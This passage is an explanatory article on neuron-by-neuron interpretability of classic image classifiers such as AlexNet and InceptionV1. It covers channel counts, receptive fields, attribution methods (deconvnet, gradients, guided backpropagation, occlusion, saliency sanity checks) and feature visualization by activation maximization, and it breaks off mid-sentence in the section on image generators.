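# Studying AlexNet and other classic vision networks neuron by neuron

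## What is being looked at when a vision network is studied neuron by neuron?

Neuron-by-neuron study is a branch of interpretability, the research that tries to work out how a trained neural network arrives at its output. Researchers pick a few well-known image classifiers and document every neuron, usually on its own page. For example, neuron 4c:447 is number 447 in layer 4c of InceptionV1, a classifier that Google researchers built in 2014. Its page in Microscope, a catalogue that OpenAI put online in 2020, consists mostly of pictures. One is an artificial image whose pixels were adjusted by an optimization program to make the neuron respond as strongly as possible. Others are the pieces of real photographs from the training data that drew the largest responses. Synced (2020) also lists "synthetic tuning" among the catalogue's displays. This is a plot, based on an idea from neuroscience,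 of how strongly a neuron responds to a series of test patterns.

To illustrate the kind of claim people make, OpenAI's announcement describes a researcher who speculates that 4c:447 is a car detector, which the network builds from a wheel detector (4b:373) and a window detector (4b:237). OpenAI did not present this as a finding. A colleague who doubts the claim can check all three pages. If the photographs for 4b:373 mostly showed dinner plates and clock faces, the claim that it detects wheels would need revising. Another catalogue of the same network has a plainer layout. Its page *conv2d0 · Channel 0* has room for one optimized image and ten ImageNet photographs in order of activation, each beside a crop of the region most responsible for the activation. The page describes the optimized image as "a visual hypothesis", which seems suitably cautious.

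Researchers hope at least for a shared record, so that people at different institutions can argue about the same neuron. The larger hope is to reverse engineer a network by explaining what it does from its individual neurons and the connections between them. It is far from obvious that this can work. The MIT CSAIL group behind Network Dissection, a project that measures how interpretable neurons are, shows neurons with labels such as "heads", "lamps" and "stairways", but calls such observations "just a hint" that deep networks may not be completely opaque.

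### AlexNet, from pixels to channels

AlexNet is the easiest network to learn the parts on. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton described it in 2012 in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. They entered it in an annual competition based on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Competitors got about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories, and an answer counted as wrong if the true category was not among a program's five best guesses. AlexNet's entry had an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. That entry averaged seven networks, as *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, points out. Researchers take apart a single network, which had an error rate of about 18% on its own.

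No one specified what any part of AlexNet should detect. In a prologue to the 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the network's three creators recall that a leading conference had once rejected a paper by Yann LeCun and his collaborators because neural networks "provided no insight into how to design a vision system". AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet competition without providing that insight. Training adjusted some 60 million numbers, called weights, to raise the probability of the correct label, and any insight they hold has to be found by studying the trained network.

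A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. AlexNet takes a square of 227 by 227 pixels. (The 2012 paper gives 224, but the course notes in Stanford CS231n's *Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs / ConvNets)* show that 224 does not fit the geometry of the first layer, and suggest that Krizhevsky padded the image without mentioning it.)

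AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters. Each filter is a block of 363 weights, 11 pixels wide, 11 high and 3 colours deep. The network lays the filter over one corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, adds up the products and adds a learned number called the bias. Then it moves the filter 4 pixels along and repeats this until it has covered the image. This process is called convolution, and the size of the step is called the stride.

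A one-dimensional case shows why a weighted sum can detect something. Take the filter (1, 0, −1), which appears as an example in the Stanford notes, and lay it over three pixels with brightness 9, 9 and 2. The sum is 9 − 2 = 7. On an even strip of 9, 9, 9 it is 0, and on 2, 9, 9 it is −7. AlexNet then applies a rule called ReLU (for rectified linear unit), which replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the others alone. So this filter responds where brightness falls from left to right, and stays at zero where brightness is even or rises. Written out for a first-layer filter:

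activation at (i, j) = max(0, b + Σ w(u, v, c) · x(4i + u, 4j + v, c))

Here x is the pixel values, w the weights and b the bias. The sum runs over the 11 rows u, 11 columns v and 3 colours c of the window. The result is the activation, which is the filter's output at that position.

Each filter fits into the image at (227 − 11)/4 + 1 = 55 positions across and 55 down, so its output is a 55 by 55 map of activations, called a channel. The 96 filters produce 96 channels, which together make up the output of the first layer. Krizhevsky and colleagues note that the order of the channels is arbitrary and set before training starts.

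Next comes pooling, which shrinks the maps. AlexNet passes a 3-by-3 window over each channel in steps of 2 and keeps only the largest activation in the window, so a 55-by-55 map becomes one of 27 by 27. The exact position of a response gets blurred, and the network becomes a little more tolerant of small shifts. The second layer then does to the pooled channels what the first did to the red, green and blue values. Its 256 filters take weighted sums over channels, so they respond to arrangements of whatever the first layer detects. Three more convolutional layers follow, with 384, 384 and 256 channels, and pooling comes again after the second and the fifth. (After the first and second layers the network also rescales each activation according to those of neighbouring channels at the same spot, a step that later designs dropped.)

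The last three layers are fully connected and have 4,096, 4,096 and 1,000 neurons. Each neuron has a separate weight for every output of the previous layer, so these layers have no sliding filters and produce no feature maps. The network converts the final 1,000 outputs into probabilities, one for each category.

### 650,000 neurons or 1,376

Krizhevsky and colleagues report that AlexNet has 650,000 neurons, a figure most descriptions repeat. A catalogue of its convolutional layers has 1,376 entries. Both numbers are correct, but the first counts every position in every feature map as a separate neuron, while the second counts channels.

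| Convolutional layer | Filter width | Channels | Positions per channel | Channels × positions | Receptive field (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 96 | 55 × 55 | 290,400 | 11 |
| 2 | 5 | 256 | 27 × 27 | 186,624 | 51 |
| 3 | 3 | 384 | 13 × 13 | 64,896 | 99 |
| 4 | 3 | 384 | 13 × 13 | 64,896 | 131 |
| 5 | 3 | 256 | 13 × 13 | 43,264 | 163 |
| Total | | 1,376 | | 650,080 | |

AlexNet's convolutional layers alone have 650,080 positions, and the 9,192 neurons in its fully connected layers bring the total to 659,272. It is hard to say whether the paper's round figure of 650,000 was calculated this way. The paper's diagram gives the first layer 253,440 neurons, which would make the total 622,312, and the abstract in the conference's online record gives 500,000.

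Channels are the sensible unit for studying what the network has learned. All 3,025 positions of a first-layer channel use the same 363 weights and the same bias, so they are one detector applied in 3,025 places, and a description of one covers them all. According to Stanford CS231n, the first layer would need about 105.7 million parameters if every position had separate weights, compared with 34,944 with sharing. From here on, "neuron" means a channel, and "a neuron at one position" means a single number in its map. The fully connected layers have no maps, so each output there counts as a neuron, which brings AlexNet's total to 10,568.

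The terminology is not consistent across the literature. Many papers use "unit" where others use "neuron", and the Stanford notes use "neuron" for a single position.

### How much of the image can affect one neuron

A first-layer neuron at one position depends only on an 11-by-11 patch of pixels, called its receptive field. Receptive fields are larger in later layers because each neuron takes input from several positions in the previous layer, and each of those covers a different patch of the image.

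*Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Araujo, Norris and Sim, 2019) derives a formula for the exact size of a receptive field. A filter or pooling window of width k widens the field by (k − 1) × d, where d is the distance in image pixels between neighbouring positions of the incoming map. After AlexNet's first layer, d is 4 because that layer's filters move 4 pixels at a time. Each pooling step doubles d.

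The calculation starts from 11 pixels. The first pooling window is 3 wide, which adds 2 × 4 and makes 19. The second layer's filters are 5 wide and d is now 8, so they add 4 × 8 and the field reaches 51. The second pooling step adds 2 × 8, which makes 67, and doubles d to 16. Each of the three remaining convolutional layers has filters of width 3 and adds 2 × 16, which gives 99, 131 and 163. The last pooling step adds another 2 × 16, which makes 195 pixels, the value Araujo and colleagues list for AlexNet.

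A fifth-layer neuron at one position can respond to a square, its receptive field, that covers about half the area of the image. A catalogue of neurons need not show the whole photograph that excited a neuron, because nothing outside the receptive field can have contributed to the response.

In practice, most of a neuron's receptive field contributes little to its activation. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, measured this on networks with AlexNet's architecture. They took the images that activated a neuron most, covered a small patch of each image at about 5,000 different places, and recorded how much the activation changed each time. After the first pooling step, the measured field was 17.9 pixels wide on average, close to the theoretical 19. After the last, it was 70.3 pixels, compared with a theoretical 195, with a wide spread between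 neurons. These are averages over the images that activated each neuron most, and on other images the neuron may well depend on other parts of its field. But Luo, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, similarly found that influence follows a bell curve and that the effective field takes up only a fraction of the theoretical one. Araujo and colleagues explain that the centre counts for more because a pixel there has more paths through the network to the neuron than a pixel near the edge.

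### Why only the first layer's weights make pictures

In the first layer, a neuron's purpose can be read from its weights without looking at photographs. The 363 weights of a filter form an 11-by-11 grid with one number each for red, green and blue at every point, which is the format of a small colour image. Shifting and scaling the numbers so that zero becomes mid-grey produces a picture of what the filter matches. Dive into Deep Learning shows all 96 filters in a single figure, and most are edges, stripes and blobs of colour.

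A second-layer filter is 5 wide, 5 high and 48 deep. The 48 numbers at each point are weights on the outputs of 48 first-layer neurons, so the filter can't be shown directly as a colour image, which has only three channels. One could print it as 48 small grey squares, but to interpret them a person would have to remember what all 48 neurons detect. By the fifth layer, a filter has 3 × 3 × 192 = 1,728 weights, each on the output of a neuron that also needs explaining.

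A researcher also cannot multiply the layers together to get one large filter over pixels, because ReLU sets some activations to zero, pooling discards most of them, and which ones remain depends on the image. A neuron in the second layer or above therefore has no fixed set of pixel weights. This is why catalogues rely on photographs and optimized images, which are evidence of how a neuron behaves but not of how the network computes that behavior.

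### The other specimens, and why they are old

Three more families of network are also studied often. VGG, from Oxford in 2014, is a deep, regular stack of 3-by-3 filters. InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, runs filters of several sizes side by side and joins their outputs into one layer. ResNet, from Microsoft in 2015, adds the input of each block of layers back to its output, which made it practical to train networks more than a hundred layers deep. In the deeper networks, the theoretical receptive field is no longer informative because it can be larger than the whole image. Araujo and colleagues compute a field of 483 pixels for a 50-layer ResNet, more than twice the width of the usual input image.

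Studying a vision network neuron by neuron means studying an architecture with one particular set of trained weights. Zhou and colleagues compared two networks with AlexNet's layout, one trained on ImageNet's objects and the other on 2.4 million pictures of scenes. They ran about 200,000 images through both, roughly half objects and half scenes, and picked out the 100 that activated each layer most strongly. After the second pooling step the networks were similar, with 55 of the 100 images coming from ImageNet in the object-trained network and 47 in the scene-trained one. In the last hidden layer the counts were 78 and 24. A statement about "neuron 138 of AlexNet" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which trained copy it refers to.

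All of these networks are long out of date as classifiers. In 2020, OpenAI argued for studying them anyway by comparing them to model organisms in biology, such as the fruit fly. Biologists learned a great deal by having many laboratories work on the same few organisms, and Microscope covers a few vision networks for the same reason. OpenAI also pointed out that visualizing a whole network systematically can take hundreds of GPU hours, so it is wasteful for every group to repeat the work.

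In 2026 the case for studying these networks rests more on the fact that their weights don't change. A researcher can test a decade-old claim on the same weights, which is hard to do with a commercial model that its owner keeps private or replaces every few months. The old networks are also small enough to examine completely. AlexNet's convolutional layers hold about 2.3 million weights, under 4% of its total, and a patient person could look at all 1,376 neurons in them. Training a new copy took Krizhevsky and colleagues five to six days but takes hours on a modern GPU, so researchers can quickly check whether a neuron appears again in a second copy.

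A model organism may not be typical of its kind, and AlexNet is unusual in one respect. Its inventors had two graphics cards with 3 gigabytes of memory each, so they put half of the channels on each card and let the halves exchange information only at certain layers. As a result, a second-layer filter is 48 deep even though the first layer has 96 channels. Later designs dropped the split, so a researcher who finds something strange in AlexNet has to look for it in another network before attributing it to vision networks in general.

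## Which pixels make a neuron fire?

The most direct way to find out what a neuron responds to is to run a large set of photographs through the network and keep the ones that produce the largest activations. A fifth-layer neuron in AlexNet outputs a 13-by-13 map for each photograph. A program records the largest activation in each map and its position, then sorts the photographs by that activation. It crops each of the top few photographs to the neuron's receptive field at the recorded position, a square of 163 by 163 pixels. These crops are called the neuron's dataset examples.

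Dataset examples are real images, which is their main advantage as evidence. But they are a very small and extreme sample. A catalogue page with ten photographs shows ten of the about 200 million activations that a fifth-layer neuron outputs over the 1.2 million training images.

A more serious problem is that a crop contains everything in the receptive field, whether or not it contributed to the activation. Suppose all ten crops show a dog on a lawn. The neuron could be responding to dogs, fur, grass or the colour green, and more photographs of dogs on lawns would not help anyone decide which. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) concludes that researchers can't rely on highly activating examples alone, and that causal explanations need other methods, such as attribution. Attribution gives each pixel a score for its part in the activation. There are several ways to calculate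 these scores, and they often give different results.

### Running the network backwards

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, traced single activations back to the pixels with what they call a deconvolutional network, or deconvnet. It learns nothing of its own. It takes the filters of a trained network and applies them in reverse order:

1. Run the photograph through the network as usual. For every pooling window, record which position held the largest activation. Zeiler and Fergus call these records switches.
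2. In the layer under study, set every activation to zero except one, the chosen neuron at one position.
3. Undo the pooling. Put each value back at the position that its switch recorded, and fill the rest of the window with zeros.
4. Replace negative values with zero, as ReLU does on the way up.
5. Apply the layer's filters in transposed form. On the way up, a filter turns a window of inputs into one number. On the way down, one number multiplies all the weights and spreads out over the window, and where windows overlap the results add up.
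6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each layer below (leaving out step 3 where there is no pooling) until the result has the format of an image.

The filter (1, 0, −1) from the previous section had an activation of 7 on three pixels with brightness 9, 9 and 2. Step 5 turns that 7 into 7 × (1, 0, −1) = (7, 0, −7), a picture of an edge that is bright on the left and dark on the right. The middle pixel is blank in the deconvnet's picture because its weight is zero and it contributed nothing to the activation, whereas a crop would show it as brightly as the left one.

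The same difference appears in deep layers. Zeiler and Fergus show the nine strongest activations of each neuron twice, once as crops and once as deconvnet pictures. The crops for one fifth-layer neuron seem to have little in common, since the objects in the foreground are all different. The deconvnet pictures contain mainly the grass behind them. (The same pictures revealed faults in AlexNet's first two layers, which Zeiler and Fergus then redesigned.)

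A deconvnet picture shows how a neuron responds to one photograph, not how it responds in general. The switches come from that photograph, so the picture resembles a small piece of it, with some structures strengthened and others faded.

### Gradients, and the trouble at the ReLU

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, asked how much the output would change if one pixel changed slightly. In a purely linear model the weights would be the answer. A deep network is not linear, but close to a given image x₀ a linear function approximates it:

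a(x) ≈ w · x + b, where w = ∂a/∂x at x = x₀

Here a is the activation and w is its gradient, with one number for each pixel and colour. The map takes the largest absolute value over the three colours c:

M(i, j) = max over c of |w(i, j, c)|

Simonyan and colleagues applied this to the score of a category such as "dog", but the calculation is the same for any neuron at one position and takes a single backward pass through the network. To show that the maps contain information about location, they used the maps to enter ImageNet's 2013 contest for locating objects. Their network, trained only on category labels, had an error rate of 46.4%. The winner had an error rate of 29.9%, but it was trained on labelled object positions.

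A gradient measures how sensitive an activation is to a pixel, which can differ from how much the pixel contributes to it. Suppose an activation rises with the brightness x of one pixel until x reaches 1, and then stays at 1. (Two ReLU layers can produce this, as 1 − max(0, 1 − x).) At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the map shows the pixel as irrelevant, yet turning the pixel black would remove the whole activation. To fix this, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed integrated gradients in 2017. The method averages the gradient over a series of images that runs from a blank baseline to the photograph, and multiplies the average by the pixel's difference from the baseline. In the example, the gradient is 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and 0 as x goes from 1 to 2. The average is 0.5, and 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is the full activation.

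Simonyan and colleagues also showed that the deconvnet computes nearly the same thing as the gradient. The convolution and pooling steps match exactly, and the two methods differ only in how they go backwards through a ReLU. The gradient passes through if the neuron there was active on the photograph, while the deconvnet lets a signal through if the signal itself is positive, whether or not the neuron was active.

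Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, needed a third rule because they had trained a network with no pooling layers, and therefore no switches. Without switches, the deconvnet produced no recognizable structure from the higher layers. Their method, guided backpropagation, imposes both conditions, passing a signal back only if the neuron was active and the signal is positive.

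A small example shows how much the three rules can differ. Suppose a neuron takes input from three neurons A, B and C in the layer below, with weights 2, −1 and 3. For one photograph, their values before ReLU are 4, 2 and −1. ReLU sets C's output to zero, so the upper neuron's activation is 2 × 4 − 1 × 2 + 3 × 0 = 6.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value before ReLU | 4 | 2 | −1 |
| Weight to the upper neuron | 2 | −1 | 3 |
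| Signal passed down by the gradient | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Signal passed down by the deconvnet | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Signal passed down by guided backpropagation | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The deconvnet gives the most credit to C, which was inactive. Guided backpropagation avoids that mistake, but it also drops B, which was active and lowered the activation of the neuron under study. Springenberg and colleagues designed it to exclude neurons that lower that activation. Guided backpropagation gave them much sharper pictures than either older method, with or without switches.

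### Covering part of the photograph

Occlusion only runs the network forwards, so it avoids the question of what to do at a ReLU on the way back. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph and, at each position, recorded the activation of one neuron in the fifth layer, summed over its feature map. Where the activation drops sharply, the square is covering something the neuron depends on.

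The earlier example had pixels 9, 9 and 2, the filter (1, 0, −1) and an activation of 7. If the "square" is one grey pixel of brightness 5, covering the left pixel gives 5 − 2 = 3, a drop of 4. Covering the middle pixel changes nothing, and covering the right pixel gives 9 − 5 = 4, a drop of 3. If the square is black, with brightness 0, covering the left pixel gives −2, which ReLU turns into 0, so the activation drops by 7. Covering the right pixel raises the activation to 9. So an occlusion map depends partly on what the researcher uses to cover the image, just as integrated gradients depend on the choice of baseline.

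Occlusion can also miss redundant features. If a neuron responds to an eye anywhere in its receptive field and the photograph shows two eyes, covering either one may have no effect. Occlusion, which Zhou and colleagues also used to measure receptive fields, is slow too, because every position of the square needs its own pass through the network, while a gradient needs only one backward pass.

Zeiler and Fergus report results for three photographs in detail. In the photograph of a Pomeranian, the strongest fifth-layer neuron's activation dropped when the square covered the dog's face, and the deconvnet picture also showed the face. They take this agreement as validation of the deconvnet, although three photographs are limited evidence.

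They also tracked the probability of the correct category, which did not always change with the neuron's activation. In a photograph of a car, the strongest fifth-layer neuron responded to lettering on the car, but covering a wheel lowered the probability more. In another photograph, the strongest neuron responded to people's faces, while the classification depended on the dog. Finding the pixels that activate a neuron therefore doesn't show which pixels determined the network's classification.

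### Maps that survive random weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a test that doesn't require knowing what a good map looks like. Researchers make a map, replace the network's trained weights with random numbers, and make the map again. A random network has learned nothing, so if the map stays the same, it can't have been showing what the trained network learned.

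"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomized the weights of Inception v3, a later relative of InceptionV1, in 17 stages from the output down to the first layer. The gradient maps changed, but the maps from guided backpropagation stayed almost the same even when every weight was random.

In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to memorize over 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images, but guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as positive evidence for the network's answer.

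Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. After the top layers were randomized, the correlation between the signed scores in the old and new maps fell to about zero. But when the signs were ignored, the maps were still similar, and a person could still make out the bird from the test photograph in the new one. Adebayo and colleagues attribute this to the multiplication by pixel values, which leaves the photograph visible in the map. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) counts only two of the methods as having fully passed the tests.

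A map can look sensible even when the weights are random because it can pick out edges in the image. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that uses no network, and found some of the maps strikingly similar to it. They also worked through a network with a single random 3-by-3 filter, a ReLU and a sum over all positions. The gradient at a pixel depends on which of the nine filter positions around it get through the ReLU. In an even area, the same positions get through at every pixel, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, different positions get through and the gradient changes, so edges show up in the map whatever the weights are.

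An older result that Adebayo and colleagues cite may be more damaging for neuron-by-neuron study. Mahendran and Vedaldi found in 2016 that some of these maps hardly depend on which neuron the calculation starts from. A map that would look the same for the next neuron in the layer is no evidence about either neuron. The 2018 experiments concern category scores. A similar test for a neuron in the middle of the network would have to start randomizing at the neuron's own layer, because the layers above it don't affect its activation.

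The main reply is that the outcome depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contained two things, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and produced maps that clearly differed from those of a random network. On this evidence, the test gives no reason to prefer either method. The paper also concedes that nobody knows what the correct map would be.

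The two results seem compatible. Guided backpropagation may get the rough location from the network and the attractive fine detail from the photograph. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026) reports figures that fit this reading. Kim, Han and Kwak compared attribution methods on 752 images with outlined objects, again for category scores. On the network VGG16, guided backpropagation scored 0.892 on a test of whether the map points at the object, and the plain gradient scored 0.793. The gradient did better on fidelity, which measures how faithful a map is to the network's behaviour, scoring 0.093 against 0.022 for guided backpropagation. Even the best method, one of their own, reached only 0.206 on fidelity.

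Researchers still use the randomization test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for instance, includes it as a routine check on a new classifier's maps. But passing the test is only a minimum requirement, because a map can depend on the weights and still mislead.

### Attribution for single neurons in 2025 and 2026

In recent work, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation mostly serve as comparisons for newer methods. Integrated gradients are still used on single neurons. *BOLDreams* (2025), a study of models that predict brain scans, applies a version of them to individual artificial neurons, with a blank image as the baseline and some blurring to reduce noise. Its formula leaves out the multiplication by pixel values, the step that made the photograph visible in the results of the 2018 tests.

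Much of the new work is on vision transformers, where dataset crops are even less useful for finding what activated a neuron than they are in AlexNet. A fifth-layer crop in AlexNet contains the cause of the activation. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches that all exchange information in every layer, so the cause can be anywhere in the photograph, including outside the crop.

Han, Kim and Kwak studied this in a transformer trained to match images with captions (*Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, 2025). They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions (weighted combinations of neurons) from a large learned set. One direction, which they labelled "despair", was most active on a patch of bare floor, but attribution traced the activation to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. They inspected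 the first 100 directions in each layer by eye and found such mismatches in hardly any of them before layer 9, but in about 14% of them in layer 22. They admit that this inspection is subjective.

Han and colleagues checked the attributions with an insertion test, which starts with a blank image, adds patches of the photograph in order of their score, and measures how fast the activation returns. Patches with high attribution scores restored it faster than patches where the direction was most active, with a modest gain even for directions whose activity was in the expected place. Kim and colleagues, from the same group, give an example where using attribution changed a direction's label. The direction's most active patches seemed arbitrary, but the attributed pixels showed three round objects in one photograph, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 in a third, so the direction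 apparently represents "three".

Like the grey square, insertion produces images unlike anything in the training data, since it shows a few patches on a blank canvas. Neither test checks whether a neuron is active partly because something is missing. Attribution, as researchers normally use it, scores the pixels that are present in a strongly activating photograph, but the filter (1, 0, −1), for example, needs darkness on the right.

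In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) measured how common this is in networks trained on ImageNet. For each neuron in the last layer before the classifier, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a 48-by-48-pixel patch into a random corner of each. The table gives the average activation afterwards.

| Patch added | VGG19 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 (a transformer) |
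|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 | −0.14 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| From images that activate the neuron most | 3.88 | 0.25 | −0.17 |
| From images that activate it least | 0.94 | 0.03 | −0.24 |

The random patches show how much of the drop comes from spoiling the photograph, which is about a tenth in the two convolutional networks. The least activating patches removed about two thirds of the activation in VGG19 and five sixths in ResNet-50. So some features actively suppress these neurons, and they are often parts of a similar category. For example, one neuron that responds to Border Collies is suppressed by features of Leonbergers, another breed of dog.

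Normal attribution can't find what suppresses the neuron, because a photograph of a Border Collie rarely has a Leonberger in it. Hesse and colleagues suggest also running attribution on images of other categories, where the suppressing feature is present and gets a negative score. Guided backpropagation is particularly unsuitable for this because it discards negative signals at every ReLU.

A simpler remedy is to show the images that activate a neuron least next to those that activate it most. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, tested how much this helps, again with directions from sparse autoencoders. They gave an AI model, GPT-5.6-Terra, evidence about a direction and asked which of two similar photographs would activate that direction more, so guessing would score 50%. On photographs of North American birds, with the image model DINOv3, GPT-5.6-Terra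 answered 66.3% correctly when shown only the most activating examples, 73.0% when low-activation examples were added, and 62.8% when given a written description of the direction instead.

Gu and colleagues were mainly interested in a third kind of evidence, pictures made by turning a direction up or down inside the network and decoding the altered activations. These pictures can separate properties that always occur together. In one case, two directions had nearly identical top images, but the decoded pictures showed that one represented the presence of a pattern and the other its density. In the bird test, adding these pictures to both kinds of example raised accuracy from 73.0% to 74.8%. On ImageNet's more varied photographs, with the same image model, adding them lowered accuracy slightly, from 76.9% to 76.2%.

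## How is an image computed that excites a chosen neuron?

The computation starts from random noise and adds whatever raises the chosen neuron's activation. The resulting image can show whether the neuron responds to dogs or to grass, which ten photographs of dogs on lawns can't. If the neuron responds to fur, adding grass doesn't raise its activation, so the image should contain fur and no lawn. *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, a study of one group of neurons in InceptionV1, describes the link between the image and the neuron's response as causal, since every pixel that differs from the starting noise is there because it made the neuron respond more strongly. This is true of the simplest version of the method, but less so of the versions that produce recognizable pictures, which also change pixels for other reasons.

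*Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) introduced the method as activation maximization. Many researchers now call both the method and the resulting images feature visualization.

### Climbing from noise

Attribution methods draw the gradient of an activation as a map. Activation maximization uses the same gradient to change the image:

x ← x + ε · ∂a/∂x

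Here x is the image, a is the activation, and ε is a small step size. A program starts from random pixels, then repeatedly computes the gradient and takes a step until the activation stops rising. Training a network works in much the same way, but it changes the weights instead of the pixels.

The image also needs some limit on its contrast. A linear neuron's activation doubles when every pixel value doubles, so without a limit there is no best image. Erhan and colleagues rescaled the image after every step to the average length of the training images (the square root of the sum of squared pixel values). Later work usually subtracts a penalty R instead, which grows as the image becomes less acceptable:

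x* = the image x that maximizes a(x) − R(x)

Take a linear neuron with two input pixels and weights 3 and 4, and let the penalty be half the squared length of the input:

a(x) − R(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 0.5(x₁² + x₂²)

The gradient is (3 − x₁, 4 − x₂), which is zero only at (3, 4). The best input is therefore (3, 4), where the activation is 3 × 3 + 4 × 4 = 25. From a random start at (1, −1), with a step size of 0.5, the program moves to (2, 1.5), (2.5, 2.75) and then (2.75, 3.375). The activation rises from −1 to 12, 18.5 and then 21.75.

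The best input is the same as the weights. Doubling the penalty would halve the contrast, giving (1.5, 2), but keep the same pattern. For a first-layer neuron, the method therefore only returns the filter, which we can already view directly. The method becomes useful in later layers, where the gradient changes with the image and no formula gives the best input. In those layers, gradient ascent can also end at a local maximum that is lower than others.

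Erhan and colleagues worked with small networks of three hidden layers, trained on handwritten digits or on patches of photographs 12 pixels wide. Most of nine random starts led to roughly the same pattern, which surprised them because they had expected local peaks to be a problem. Most of the optimized images also strongly activated only the neuron they were made for, and not the others in its layer. On patches 20 pixels wide, however, different starts led to different patterns. An AlexNet input has about 130 times as many pixels as those patches.

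### Why the plain method draws noise

In *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) ran the plain method on CaffeNet, a close copy of AlexNet, to maximize its output for "bell pepper". The network classified the result as a bell pepper, but to a person it looks like high-frequency noise, with brightness and colour changing abruptly from one pixel to the next. Such images are related to adversarial examples, which are photographs altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change a network's label, for instance from "school bus" to "ostrich".

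*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) says that nobody fully understands these patterns, but traces an important part of them to strides and pooling. AlexNet's first layer shows how strides can cause them. Its filters are 11 pixels wide and move 4 pixels at a time, so most pixels along a row fall in three windows, but every fourth pixel falls in only two. In two dimensions, a pixel falls in nine, six or four windows. The gradient at a pixel is a sum over the windows that cover it, so it tends to contain a grid that repeats every four pixels, whatever the neuron detects. Pooling makes this worse because it sends the whole signal for each pooling window back to one position.

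The neuron does respond to the noise, so the noise isn't simply an error. But it doesn't help predict how the neuron responds to photographs.

### Keeping the noise out

One remedy is to penalize differences between neighbouring pixels. A strip with brightness 9, 9, 2, 2 has differences that add up to 7, while those of 9, 2, 9, 2 add up to 21, so the penalty pushes the image away from the flickering strip. The assumption is that neighbouring pixels in a meaningful image are mostly alike. But the penalty also works against real edges, such as the one in the first strip, because an even strip has a total of 0. Blurring the image slightly at every step has the same effect and drawback, though some filters preserve strong edges. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski et al., 2015) got clearer images by combining several such rules.

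A second remedy is to shift, rotate or resize the image at random before each step. A grid that depends on exact alignment with the network's strides should lose much of its effect when the image moves by a pixel or two, while a drawing of an eye still excites the neuron. This assumes that the neuron still responds to real things after such changes, which is reasonable for most neurons but less so for one tuned to a precise angle.

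The third remedy is to have the program adjust waves instead of pixels. Any image is a sum of waves, from coarse ones that span the whole picture to fine ones that alternate from pixel to pixel, and the Fourier transform computes how much of each wave an image contains. In photographs, neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated and coarse waves are much stronger than fine ones. Olah and colleagues therefore adjust the waves, and scale them so that a step of a given size changes coarse waves more than fine ones. They remove the correlation between red, green and blue in a similar way.

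Two pixels are enough to show the effect. Suppose the gradient is (3, −1). A plain step of size 1 adds 3 to the left pixel and takes 1 from the right, which creates a contrast of 4. Now describe the same two pixels by a coarse part u and a fine part v:

left = u + 0.1v, right = u − 0.1v

The gradient for u is 3 − 1 = 2, and for v it is 0.1 × (3 + 1) = 0.4. A step of size 1 in u and v adds 2.04 to the left pixel and 1.96 to the right, so both become brighter and hardly any contrast appears.

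This change of coordinates rules out no image, because u and v can still describe every pair of pixels. Fine detail takes longer to build up, but it still does if the gradient keeps pointing toward it. Olah and colleagues can't tell whether the change only speeds up the climb or also leads it to different peaks. Their images kept improving as they added steps, which suggests that the climb had not finished. But the new coordinates also reduced noise when every other remedy was turned off.

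Their full recipe takes 2,560 steps in this space. At each step the program pads the image, shifts it by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees, shifts it again by up to 8 pixels, and crops off the padding. They published the code as the open-source library Lucid, along with optimized images for every neuron in InceptionV1. Researchers still use versions of the recipe. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026), for instance, applies 2,048 steps in Fourier space to directions found by a sparse autoencoder.

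### Searching only among plausible pictures

Even without noise, the images often look like collages. Optimizing for "bell pepper" produces pieces of pepper scattered across the picture. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, avoided this with a learned image generator. They trained a second network, G, to take the 4,096 activations of CaffeNet's first fully connected layer and reconstruct the photograph that produced them, with an added reward for looking real. After training, G turns any list of 4,096 numbers into a picture. The program then adjusts the list h instead of the pixels:

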